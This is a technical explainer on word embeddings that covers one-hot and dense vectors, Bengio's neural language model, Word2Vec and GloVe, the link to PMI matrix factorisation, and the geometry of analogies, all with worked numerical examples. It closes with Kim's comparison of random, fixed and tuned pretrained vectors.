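# Word embeddings, one-hot vectors and the symbols that agents invent

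## One-hot vectors, dense vectors and what it means to generalise

A word embedding is a short list of numbers that stands for a word. In natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), models coped better with unfamiliar text when embeddings replaced one-hot vectors, which make any two words equally different. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) urged the same change for artificial agents that are trained to invent their own symbols, since those symbols are usually one-hot vectors too. Does the comparison between words and invented symbols hold?

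The answer depends on what embeddings did for language, which takes a little arithmetic to explain. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which you can read as the coordinates of a point. The dot product of two vectors of the same length is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The distance between two vectors is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. For the same pair, the distance is √(4 + 4), or about 2.83.

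A word's one-hot vector has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Here are the one-hot and dense vectors for five words. The dense numbers are made up for illustration; a real system would learn them.

| Word | One-hot vector | Dense vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
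| bedroom | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| room | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| thinking | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (−0.7, 0.3) |

Any two different one-hot vectors have their 1s in different positions, so every product in their dot product contains a zero and the total is 0. Subtracting one from the other leaves a single 1 and a single −1, whose squares add up to 2, so the distance between them is √2. This is true of all ten pairs, and would be true of every pair in a vocabulary of 100,000 words. "Cat" is therefore exactly as far from "dog" as from "thinking". With the dense vectors, "cat" is 0.14 from "dog" and 1.61 from "thinking".

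Stacking the dense vectors gives the embedding table, here a matrix E with five rows (one per word) and two columns (one per dimension).

### A network fed one-hot vectors already learns dense ones

Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row of the table. For "dog":

```
(0, 1, 0, 0, 0) × E
  = (0×0.9 + 1×0.8 + 0×0.1 + 0×0.2 + 0×(−0.7),
     0×0.1 + 1×0.2 + 0×0.9 + 0×0.8 + 0×0.3)
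  = (0.8, 0.2)
```

Now, the first layer of an ordinary neural network performs just this kind of multiplication. It takes an input x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector and passes the result through some non-linear function. If x is one-hot, then xW is a row of W, and training adjusts that row whenever the word turns up. So the network learns a dense vector for each word in its first layer, whether or not its designer had embeddings in mind. Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, spells this out and calls the remaining differences "small and subtle". (Practical programs skip the multiplication and look the row up directly.)

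This means that the switch from one-hot to dense vectors cannot by itself explain the gains in language processing. The same applies to agents that receive one-hot symbols from a partner, since they also have a first layer. Three things can still differ between the two approaches, and the gains must come from them.

A linear model on one-hot inputs has no hidden layer, and so no compact table of word vectors. Where there is a table, its designer chooses the number of columns. If there are far fewer columns than words, the words cannot all be equally far apart, because in d dimensions at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance from one another. In the plane the limit is three, the corners of an equilateral triangle, so if five words are placed in two dimensions, some will be closer together than others. Training has to make the right words neighbours, because the geometry doesn't determine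 which words are close. When Goldberg wrote, word vectors usually had between 50 and a few hundred dimensions. Tables have since grown. According to the tutorial *Embeddings*, the table in the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 248,320 rows and 1,024 columns, or some 254 million numbers.

An explicit embedding table also makes it easier to reuse what a network learns about a word. Suppose a network reads the previous word and the next word, each as a one-hot vector in its own part of the input. Its first layer then has one row for "previous word is dog" and an unrelated row for "next word is dog". A network with an explicit embedding table can use the same row in both places, so that each occurrence of "dog" helps to train it. Goldberg treats the choice between shared and separate rows as an empirical one, since a word may behave differently in the two positions. The table can also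 be reused for another task, which is harder to do with weights that belong to one network's input layer.

The training data probably matters most. Training changes a word's row only when the word appears in the input. If "dog" never appears, its row keeps its random starting values, which are not useful. A table trained beforehand on a large body of ordinary text will already have a sensible row for "dog" when a smaller task begins.

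### One training step on "cat"

To generalise is to carry over what training on some cases has taught to cases that training did not include. A very small classifier shows how the choice of vectors affects this. Its job is to decide whether a word names an animal. It computes a score s = w · x, where x is the word's vector and w is a vector of weights, and turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One step of training on a word with the correct answer y (1 for yes, 0 for no) changes the weights by this rule, with the step size set to 1:

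w ← w + (y − p) x

All weights start at zero, so every word scores 0 and gets a probability of 0.5. The only training example is "cat", with the answer yes. The step adds 0.5 times the vector for "cat" to the weights, and the scores become:

| Word | Score with one-hot inputs | Score with dense inputs |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| dog | 0 | 0.37 |
| bedroom | 0 | 0.09 |
| room | 0 | 0.13 |
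| thinking | 0 | −0.30 |

With one-hot inputs, training on "cat" changes only the score of "cat". With dense inputs, it also moves the score of "dog" nearly as far in the same direction, and moves the score of "thinking" in the opposite direction. A training step on word a changes the score of word b by (y − p) times the dot product a · b. The dot product is therefore the rate at which learning transfers from one word to another, and it is 0 for any two different one-hot vectors.

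This transfer happens even when it is unhelpful. If the task is instead to decide whether a word names an animal that barks, and each classifier is trained once on "cat" with the answer no, the dense classifier scores "dog" at −0.37, a probability of about 0.41. What it learned about cats has moved it towards the wrong answer, whereas the one-hot classifier leaves "dog" at 0.5. Goldberg notes that the general argument for dense vectors assumes good vectors are already available. In 2015 he thought one-hot inputs might do better where there are few features and plenty of training data, or where one does not want to share information between distinct words, but he saw no strong evidence either way. Agents that share a handful of symbols may well be in one of these situations.

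### Where good vectors could come from

The dense vectors in the toy example work because someone chose them to work. For a real vocabulary, the similarities need another source, and linguists proposed one long before there were networks to use it. Their idea, now known as the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

The American linguist Zellig Harris gave the idea a fairly exact form. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defines the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, where an environment consists of the other elements that occur with it, each in its position. Harris observed that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. His example is "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same sentences, apart from a few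 that contain both, such as a remark that an oculist is only an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of their environments but rarely takes their place in a sentence about having one's eyes examined. Harris was concerned with how often such environments occur with each word, not with whether the resulting sentences are true, and he thought this frequency could be measured, at least roughly.

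Harris denied that the structure of a language matches an independent structure of meanings piece for piece. He added in a footnote that Y. Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist example to him, did not believe one could establish that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution at all.

The British linguist J. R. Firth coined the slogan "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" in 1957. Textbooks tend to cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette's *What company do words keep?* returns to the original texts and finds that their theories differ in many ways. Harris's theory covers only the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth's also covers the wider setting in which words occur. Harris held that a distributional description is complete without any appeal to meaning. Word embeddings follow Harris here, since they are learned from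 text alone. Agents that invent symbols mostly have a task and very little text, so it is not clear that the distributional hypothesis applies to them.

### Bengio's cat and dog

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, put dense word vectors inside a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. They were addressing the problem that the number of possible word sequences is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000^10, or 10^50, ten-word sequences, so a table of their probabilities would have 10^50 − 1 free entries (the last is fixed because probabilities add up to 1). No body of text is large enough to estimate them all, and nearly every ten-word sequence a model is used on will be absent from its training text.

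The standard models of the time, n-grams, dealt with this by counting only short runs of words, typically three. For an unseen run they fell back on shorter ones. Bengio and colleagues objected that these models ignored everything more than a word or two back and did not represent similarity between words. They argued that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room", because the words that differ play similar roles. An n-gram model gets little from the first sentence when it scores the second, because they share only the word "in".

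Their network has an embedding table C with one row per word. To predict the next word it looks up the rows of the preceding n − 1 words, all in the same table, and joins them end to end into one long vector x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary as

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

where b, W, U, d and H are weights and tanh is a smooth function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the table and the other weights together so as to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. *Video (language) modeling* (2014) contains the same model written with one-hot vectors at the input and a matrix multiplication after them, which is the row lookup again.

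If the text contains both "the cat is" and "the dog is" many times, training tends to pull the rows for "cat" and "dog" towards the same region, because the weights after the table are the same in both cases and have to produce a high probability for "is" from either row. Harris's correlation thus serves as a training signal. The rest of the network is a smooth function of the rows, so a small change in a row changes the probability only a little. Training on one sentence therefore also raises the probability of similar sentences. In the example, six of the seven positions have an alternative (the/a, cat/dog, is/was, walking/running, the/a, bedroom/room), which makes 2^6 = 64 sentences, and seeing any one of them helps with the other 63.

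A model that uses dense vectors needs far fewer parameters than a full table of word sequences. With a vocabulary of 16,383 words, four words of context, 60-dimensional word vectors and 50 hidden units, Bengio and colleagues' formula gives about 5.8 million weights. A full table for five-word sequences would need about 10^21 entries.

They tested the model on the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The best n-gram model scored 312 and the best neural network 252. On Associated Press news, with about 14 million words for training, the n-gram model scored 117 and the neural network 109, but the network took three weeks to train on 40 processors.

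The dense vectors don't account for all of that gap. The winning networks also used more context and averaged their predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model. The Brown results allow a fairer comparison. With only two words of context and no averaging, the network scored 293, against 323 for a good three-word n-gram model and 312 for a version that sorted words into 500 classes, which already captured similarity crudely. The network still beat the class-based model, but by only about 6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues believed that the learned vectors were the main reason for the improvement, though they gave no figures for a network without them.

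They also pointed out that giving each word a single point in the space works badly for words with several senses. In one experiment, they replaced the learned rows with fixed vectors, computed by compressing counts of how often words occur near one another, but these did not work. Ten years later, Word2Vec and GloVe got very useful vectors from much the same counts.

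## How Word2Vec and GloVe turn word counts into vectors

Word2Vec and GloVe are methods for turning a large body of plain text into an embedding table. A team at Google released Word2Vec in 2013, and GloVe came from Stanford University in 2014. Bengio's network also produced a table of dense vectors, but the layers after the table took most of the computation. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden layer. They reasoned that a simpler model might represent text less precisely but could learn from far more of it.

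### The context window

Word2Vec moves along the text one word at a time. The word it has reached is the centre word, and the words within C places on either side are its context words. In "The cat is walking in the bedroom" with C = 2, the context words of "walking" are "cat", "is", "in" and "the". Nearer words tend to be more closely related to the centre word, so Word2Vec gives them more weight by drawing a random whole number R between 1 and C at each position and using only R words on each side. With C = 5, it always uses the immediate neighbours, and it uses the fifth word away one time in five.

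Two models learn from these windows. Continuous bag-of-words averages the dense vectors of the context words and predicts the centre word from the average, so the order of the context words makes no difference (hence "bag"). Skip-gram does the reverse, using the centre word to predict each context word separately.

Mikolov and colleagues compared models by the number of parameters each training example uses. Suppose the vocabulary has a million words and the vectors have 300 dimensions. An older network that reads 8 words into a hidden layer of 500 units has 8 × 300 × 500 = 1.2 million weights between the vectors and the hidden layer alone. By their formulas, continuous bag-of-words with 8 context words uses about 8,400 parameters, and skip-gram with C = 10 uses about 63,000. Both figures assume a shortcut in the softmax, the model's last step.

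### The softmax and its cost

Skip-gram gives each word two dense vectors: v, for when it is the centre word, and u, for when it is a context word. In its basic form, the model gives context word o, seen next to centre word c, the probability

p(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

This formula is the softmax. The numerator is large when the two vectors have a large dot product. The denominator sums over every word w in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises the average of log p over all the pairs in the text.

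The sum makes this impractical because a vocabulary has between 10^5 and 10^7 words, and the model would need a dot product with each of them for every pair it trains on. The 2013 models avoid this with the hierarchical softmax, which puts the words at the leaves of a binary tree and replaces the one big choice with a series of left-or-right choices. With a million words, a balanced tree needs about 20 choices to reach a word. Mikolov and colleagues used a Huffman tree, which gives frequent words shorter paths.

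### Negative sampling

In a second paper that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave up on computing the probabilities at all. They only wanted good vectors, so an easier task would do if it produced them. In negative sampling, the text supplies real pairs of centre and context words. The program makes false pairs by combining the centre word with words it draws at random, and the model learns to tell real from false. For each real pair, training raises the quantity

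log σ(u_o · v_c) + Σ_{i=1…k} E_{w_i ~ P_n} [ log σ(−u_{w_i} · v_c) ]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the function that turned scores into probabilities in the animal classifier, and σ(u · v) is the model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real. The first term grows as the real pair's dot product rises, and the other k terms grow as the false pairs' dot products fall. E is the average over words drawn from the noise distribution P_n. In practice, the program draws k words and adds up their terms. Mikolov and colleagues found that values of k between 5 and 20 are useful for small bodies of text, and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

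They chose the noise distribution P_n(w) = U(w)^(3/4) / Z, where U(w) is the word's share of the text and Z makes the values add up to 1. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, the program draws it only 1,000 times as often. They offered no theory for the exponent, but it did much better on every task they tried than drawing words by their plain frequency or all equally often.

Word2Vec also discards many occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" next to "the" is much less informative than seeing it next to "Paris". It drops each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 10^−5. A word that makes up 5 per cent of the text loses about 98.6 per cent of its occurrences, and a word whose share is t or less loses none. With k = 5, this cut the training time on a billion words of news from 38 minutes to 14.

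### One training step

Suppose the centre word is "cat", the real context word is "purrs" and the single false one is "treaty" (k = 1). The vectors have two dimensions and the step size is 0.5, much larger than is used in practice. The update rule resembles the animal classifier's, except that it also changes the vectors. The error is 1 − σ(u · v) for a real pair and −σ(u · v) for a false one.

```
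cat · purrs  = (1, 0) · (0, 1)  = 0    σ = 0.50   error = +0.50
cat · treaty = (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1    σ = 0.73   error = −0.73

purrs  ← (0, 1)  + 0.5 × 0.50 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 1)
treaty ← (1, −1) − 0.5 × 0.73 × (1, 0) = (0.63, −1)
cat    ← (1, 0)  + 0.5 × [0.50 × (0, 1) − 0.73 × (1, −1)]
       = (0.63, 0.62)
```

The step raises the model's probability that "cat" and "purrs" are a real pair from 0.50 to 0.68, and lowers the probability for "cat" and "treaty" from 0.73 to 0.45. It changes only three vectors.

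The objective contains only dot products between a v vector and a u vector, so training never compares two centre words directly. As in Bengio's network, words that appear among the same words still tend to end up near each other, here because each word's v vector moves towards the u vectors of the words around it. This is only an intuition, and working out what the v vectors look like after training takes more mathematics.

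### GloVe starts from ratios of probabilities

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) thought it wasteful to scan a text window by window when the same word pairs recur so often. Their method, GloVe (Global Vectors), goes through the text once and counts the pairs. The table entry X_ij is the number of times word j occurs in the context of word i, within ten words on either side. A word d places away adds only 1/d to the count, which favours near neighbours much as Word2Vec's random window size R does. Dividing X_ij by the row total X_i gives P_ij, the probability that a word in the context of i is j.

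The argument for GloVe begins with "ice" and "steam". Pennington and colleagues computed these probabilities from a text of 6 billion words:

| Context word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

"Water" has the highest raw probability, but it doesn't help distinguish ice from steam. The ratio is far from 1 only for "solid" and "gas", which do help. Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted vectors that reproduce the ratios P_ik / P_jk. They gave each word a vector w and a separate context vector w̃ (like v and u in skip-gram), then narrowed down the form of the model as follows.

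1. The difference w_i − w_j should carry the contrast between two words, since subtraction is the natural comparison in a vector space.
2. Its dot product with w̃_k should determine the ratio for context word k. A neural network could compute the ratio too, but it would obscure the linear structure they were after.
3. A difference of dot products should therefore become a ratio of probabilities. The exponential function does this, which gives w_i · w̃_k = log P_ik = log X_ik − log X_i.
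4. The term log X_i is the same for every k, so a constant b_i can take its place. A second constant b̃_k makes words and context words interchangeable.

The result is w_i · w̃_k + b_i + b̃_k = log X_ik. Under the formula in step 3, the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" should have a dot product of 2.19 with "solid", −2.47 with "gas", 0.31 with "water" and −0.04 with "fashion", the logarithms of the ratios. GloVe is thus designed to produce linear directions of meaning, which emerged in skip-gram without being a design goal.

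No set of short vectors can satisfy this equation for every pair of words, so GloVe looks for the closest fit. It minimises

J = Σ_{i,j} f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

where the weighting function f is

f(x) = (x/100)^(3/4) if x < 100, and 1 otherwise.

GloVe gives a weight of 0.03 to a word pair that occurs once and 0.18 to a pair that occurs ten times. The weight stops growing at a count of 100, so that pairs with "the" don't dominate. A count of zero gets a weight of zero, which avoids the undefined log 0 and lets the program skip the empty entries, 75 to 95 per cent of the table. Pennington and colleagues chose the power of 3/4 in the weighting formula by trial, and noted that it is similar to the one in Word2Vec's noise distribution.

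Building the table from 6 billion words took about 85 minutes on a single processor thread. Fitting 300-dimensional vectors then took 100 passes of 14 minutes each on 32 cores. The final vector for each word is the sum of its w and w̃, which usually worked slightly better than w alone. Stanford NLP still distributes ready-made GloVe vectors, with vocabularies of 400,000 to 2.2 million words, and has added a set dated 2024.

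### Skip-gram learns from counts as well

Skip-gram's objective includes the same term X_ij times for a word pair that occurs X_ij times, although skip-gram never builds a table of counts. Pennington and colleagues grouped these terms and found that, with the full softmax, the objective depends on the text only through the counts. Measuring the error by squared differences of logarithms and choosing the weights freely then gives GloVe's objective.

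For negative sampling, the form that people mostly use, there is a sharper result. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which number each dot product is heading for. It involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association that linguists were already using:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all the pairs in the text that join w with the context word c, and P(w) and P(c) are the two words' own shares. All three come from counts. Write #(w, c) for the number of times c occurs in the context of w, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each word, and |D| for the total number of pairs. The fraction inside the logarithm is then #(w, c) times |D|, divided by the product of the two totals. PMI is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they occur together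 more often, and negative if less often.

The proof takes one pair (w, c) and writes x for the dot product of their vectors. The text contains a = #(w, c) real pairs of this kind. The program also draws k false context words for each of the #(w) real pairs with w, and a share #(c)/|D| of the draws will be c, so it makes about b = k × #(w) × #(c)/|D| false ones. (This assumes draws by plain frequency; a similar change to the PMI formula accommodates the 3/4 power.) The part of the objective that depends on x is

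a log σ(x) + b log σ(−x)

and its slope is a σ(−x) − b σ(x). The slope is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = a/b. The left side equals e^x, so

x = log(a/b) = PMI(w, c) − log k

When the model is trained optimally, its odds that a pair is real equal the number of real pairs divided by the number of false ones. If one table holds all the v vectors and another holds all the u vectors, the product of the two tables is the matrix of PMI values, each reduced by log k. Skip-gram with negative sampling therefore implicitly factorises this matrix, writing it as a product of smaller ones.

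The proof assumes that each dot product can vary independently, which requires about as many dimensions as the matrix has independent rows. Word vectors usually have far fewer. Levy and Goldberg trained Word2Vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533, and with k = 1 it missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent at 1,000. When there are too few dimensions to fit every pair exactly, errors on frequent pairs worsen the objective more than errors on rare ones.

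Word pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity. The usual remedy is to replace every negative value with 0, which gives positive PMI. Levy and Goldberg suggest an intuition for this: people easily think of "snow" as a word that goes with "Canada" but hardly ever think of a word that doesn't. Their matrix of positive values came within 0.0001 per cent of the best possible objective value for k = 1, but it had 189,533 columns.

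### Four words, from counts to vectors

This table gives invented co-occurrence counts for four words. A word counts as its own neighbour when it appears more than once within a window.

| | cat | kitten | dog | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| kitten | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| puppy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each row and column adds up to 15, and the whole table to 60. For "cat" and "kitten", the PMI is log₂(4 × 60 / (15 × 15)) = log₂ 1.07 = 0.09. Natural logarithms would multiply every value by 0.69. Counts of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give PMI values of 1.09, 0.09, −0.91 and −1.91. We set k = 1, so there is no shift.

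An eigenvector of the PMI matrix is a list of four numbers that the matrix only scales when it multiplies them, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. One eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates cats from dogs. Multiplying it by the row for "cat" gives 1.09 + 0.09 + 0.91 + 1.91 = 4, and the other rows give 4, −4 and −4, so its eigenvalue is 4. The eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates adults from young, has eigenvalue 2. The eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) have eigenvalues −1.63 and 0.

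Two-dimensional vectors have room for two eigenvectors, and the best choice is the pair with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size. Scale each to length 1, multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off one coordinate per word:

| Word | Cat or dog | Adult or young |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.71 |
| kitten | 1 | −0.71 |
| dog | −1 | 0.71 |
| puppy | −1 | −0.71 |

The context vectors are the same as the word vectors because the table is symmetric. "Cat" is now 1.41 from "kitten", 2 from "dog" and 2.45 from "puppy", and cat − kitten + puppy = (−1, 0.71), which is "dog". The dot products of "cat" with "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "puppy" are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Each is 0.41 above the PMI it should match, and a third dimension for the list (1, 1, 1, 1) would remove the error.

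GloVe fits the same counts exactly with only two dimensions. The base-2 logarithms of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are 3, 2, 1 and 0. These equal the dot products plus 1.5, which GloVe's constants b and b̃ can supply. In general, PMI subtracts the logarithm of each word's total from log X_ij, while GloVe learns what to subtract. Negative sampling also pushes apart the vectors of words that never occur together, whereas GloVe ignores those pairs.

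For short vectors, Levy and Goldberg recommend this method, a singular value decomposition with the singular values split evenly between the two tables. They had no theoretical reason for the even split, but it worked much better on tests of meaning. The method differs slightly from Word2Vec because it gives errors on rare and common pairs equal weight.

### Which approximation Word2Vec finds

The factorisation result doesn't show what the vectors look like when 200 dimensions have to represent a matrix with 10,000 columns. Applying the four-word recipe to real PMI values gives poor vectors, because the values drop sharply for words that rarely occur together and the fit is wasted on those pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, slightly changed the training objective so that they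 could solve it exactly with the limit on dimensions in place.

They make two real changes to Word2Vec. A simple polynomial, accurate when the dot products are small, replaces the logarithms in the objective, and the weights on word pairs are such that every pair matters equally. For convenience they also assume that the vectors start very close to zero and that training moves in a smooth flow over all the data. In addition, they use a single table for centre and context words. Training then amounts to matching the dot products w_i · w_j as closely as possible to

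M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together and P_i is the probability of word i. This is the gap between observed and chance co-occurrence, relative to their average. It is close to PMI when the gap is small, but it never falls below −2, even for words that never meet.

The solution describes the whole course of training. The vectors pick up the eigenvectors of M* one after another, largest eigenvalue first. The part of the table that belongs to an eigenvalue λ grows along an S-shaped curve from a small starting value s² to λ, and it is about halfway there at time

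τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

For the four words, M* has an eigenvalue of 2.55 for the difference between cat and dog and 1.21 for the difference between adult and young. If s² is 0.0001, the model learns species at about time 4.0 and age at about 7.8. Stopping training early therefore works like choosing fewer dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues trained Word2Vec and their simplified version of it on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The growth curves agreed well. In both models the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, though much weaker ones had no clear meaning. They also tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which a program answers by adding and subtracting vectors. Word2Vec's vectors gave the right answer 68.0 per cent of the time and the simplified version's 65.1. Direct factorisation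 of M* scored 66.3, against 50.6 for positive PMI and 8.4 for plain PMI. This is strong evidence that M* is close to what Word2Vec compresses. However, the derivation is not a full proof for random starting vectors, and they did not compare their vectors with GloVe's.

### Why analogies make parallelograms

If the vectors follow from the counts, parallelograms such as cat, kitten, puppy and dog must come from some regularity in the counts. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose that each word is a set of d yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine), and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute.

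The four-word table follows this recipe with two attributes, species and age. The species factor is 1.6 if two words share a species and 0.4 if they don't, and the corresponding factors for age are 4/3 and 2/3. For "cat" with itself, the product is 1.6 × 4/3 = 2.13, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.09, the value in the PMI matrix.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI matrix has at most d + 1 eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and every word's vector is a sum of fixed contributions from its attributes. Changing one attribute shifts any word's vector by the same amount, which makes the parallelograms exact. Without the logarithm, they may be only approximate. In the four-word table, the eigenvector (1, −1, −1, 1), which represents the combination of species and age, has eigenvalue 0 in the PMI matrix but 0.8 in the matrix of plain ratios. Word vectors that are built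 from the ratios and include this fourth direction do not satisfy cat − kitten + puppy = dog.

Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes. The proof still works as long as there are many more words than attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15 per cent of the possible words, which removed over 97 per cent of the matrix, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. On Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, the logarithm gave better analogies than plain ratios at every number of dimensions they tried, as the model predicts.

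Earlier work had shown that king − queen + woman still gives "man" after removing every sentence that contains a pair stating the relation outright, such as "king" and "queen". The model predicts this because such pairs are far fewer than the other entries that depend on gender, so deleting them barely changes the leading eigenvectors. When Korchinski and colleagues set the matching entries to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy fell only slightly. They admit that the model simplifies a great deal, since a word like "bank" has several senses and some attributes only make sense within others.

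### Circles, maps and trees

Some concepts vary continuously rather than being yes-or-no attributes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They assume that, for the words of one such concept, P_ij = P_i P_j C(distance between i and j) for some function C.

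For the months, this makes each row of M* a copy of the row above, shifted one place and wrapping round from December to January. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. The once-a-year wave comes as a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues, and plotting one against the other puts the months in a circle. Faster waves add ripples to the circle. If C falls off exponentially with a range σ, on a scale where the year has length 2, the variance along the wave that repeats n times a year is proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²). With σ = 1, the once-a-year wave has 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year wave, so the circle dominates. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap round, and slow variation across a map for places.

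Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. For the US states, which lie unevenly on the map, the agreement was only qualitative. They also deleted every month-with-month entry from the matrix for 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from what remained. The months (without "May", which is ambiguous) still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a handful of such words to the months restored the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The circle thus depends on the rest of the vocabulary, which matters for agents whose whole vocabulary may be a dozen symbols.

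Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach to "is a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". The relations come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in such hierarchies. They assume that the entry of M* for two words is positive, depends only on the number of steps between them in the tree, and falls with every step. They prove that, on a regular tree, the leading eigenvector varies only with depth. The eigenvectors that separate broad branches have larger eigenvalues than those that separate finer branches.

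Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those. The decay they fitted is 1.967 e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. With these values, the largest eigenvalues are 3.47 for depth, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 for each of two finer splits, flower against tree and bird against fish. Since training captures large eigenvalues first, a model with few dimensions will separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

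Nava and Wyart checked the prediction on many binary trees sampled from WordNet, all of depth 3, the greatest depth for which they had enough examples. Word2Vec-style vectors showed the coarse-to-fine order, and so did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model that was not trained to factorise a table of counts. The assumption holds only on average. Individual pairs of words scatter around the decay curve, and the proofs do not account for that scatter.

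## What dense word vectors improved, and what they did not

Researchers who moved from one-hot to dense vectors changed three things at once. Their vectors became far shorter than the vocabulary. Training could now move words closer together or further apart. And many systems took their vectors from Word2Vec, GloVe or a similar program, which brought in statistics from millions or billions of words of unlabelled text (ordinary text, with no answers marked in it for a particular task). When a system then got better, any of the three could have been responsible. Experiments from 2010 to 2018 help to separate them, because they used representations that combine the three in different ways:

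| Representation | Much shorter than the vocabulary | Distances adjust to the task | Draws on unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vectors in a linear model | no | no | no |
| Dense vectors with a random start | yes | yes | no |
| Pretrained dense vectors, fixed | yes | no | yes |
| Pretrained dense vectors, tuned on the task | yes | yes | yes |
| Rows of positive PMI values | no | no | yes |
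| Brown clusters | yes | no | yes |

Comparing two rows that differ in only one column shows the effect of that column. For neural networks, the second row also represents one-hot inputs, since the first layer turns them into dense vectors anyway.

### Knowledge from unlabelled text

The cleanest comparison comes from Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. Kim's classifier reads a sentence as a sequence of 300-dimensional word vectors. Each of its 300 filters computes a score for every run of three, four or five neighbouring words, and the classifier keeps only the highest score from each filter. A final layer turns those 300 scores into a label. Kim trained this network with random starting vectors, with fixed Word2Vec vectors from 100 billion words of Google News, and with the same Word2Vec vectors tuned on the task. The figures are percentages of correct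 labels:

| Task | Random start | Pretrained, fixed | Pretrained, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Stanford film sentiment, five grades | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Stanford film sentiment, two grades | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Type of question | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Product reviews, good or bad | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
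| Opinion, positive or negative | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

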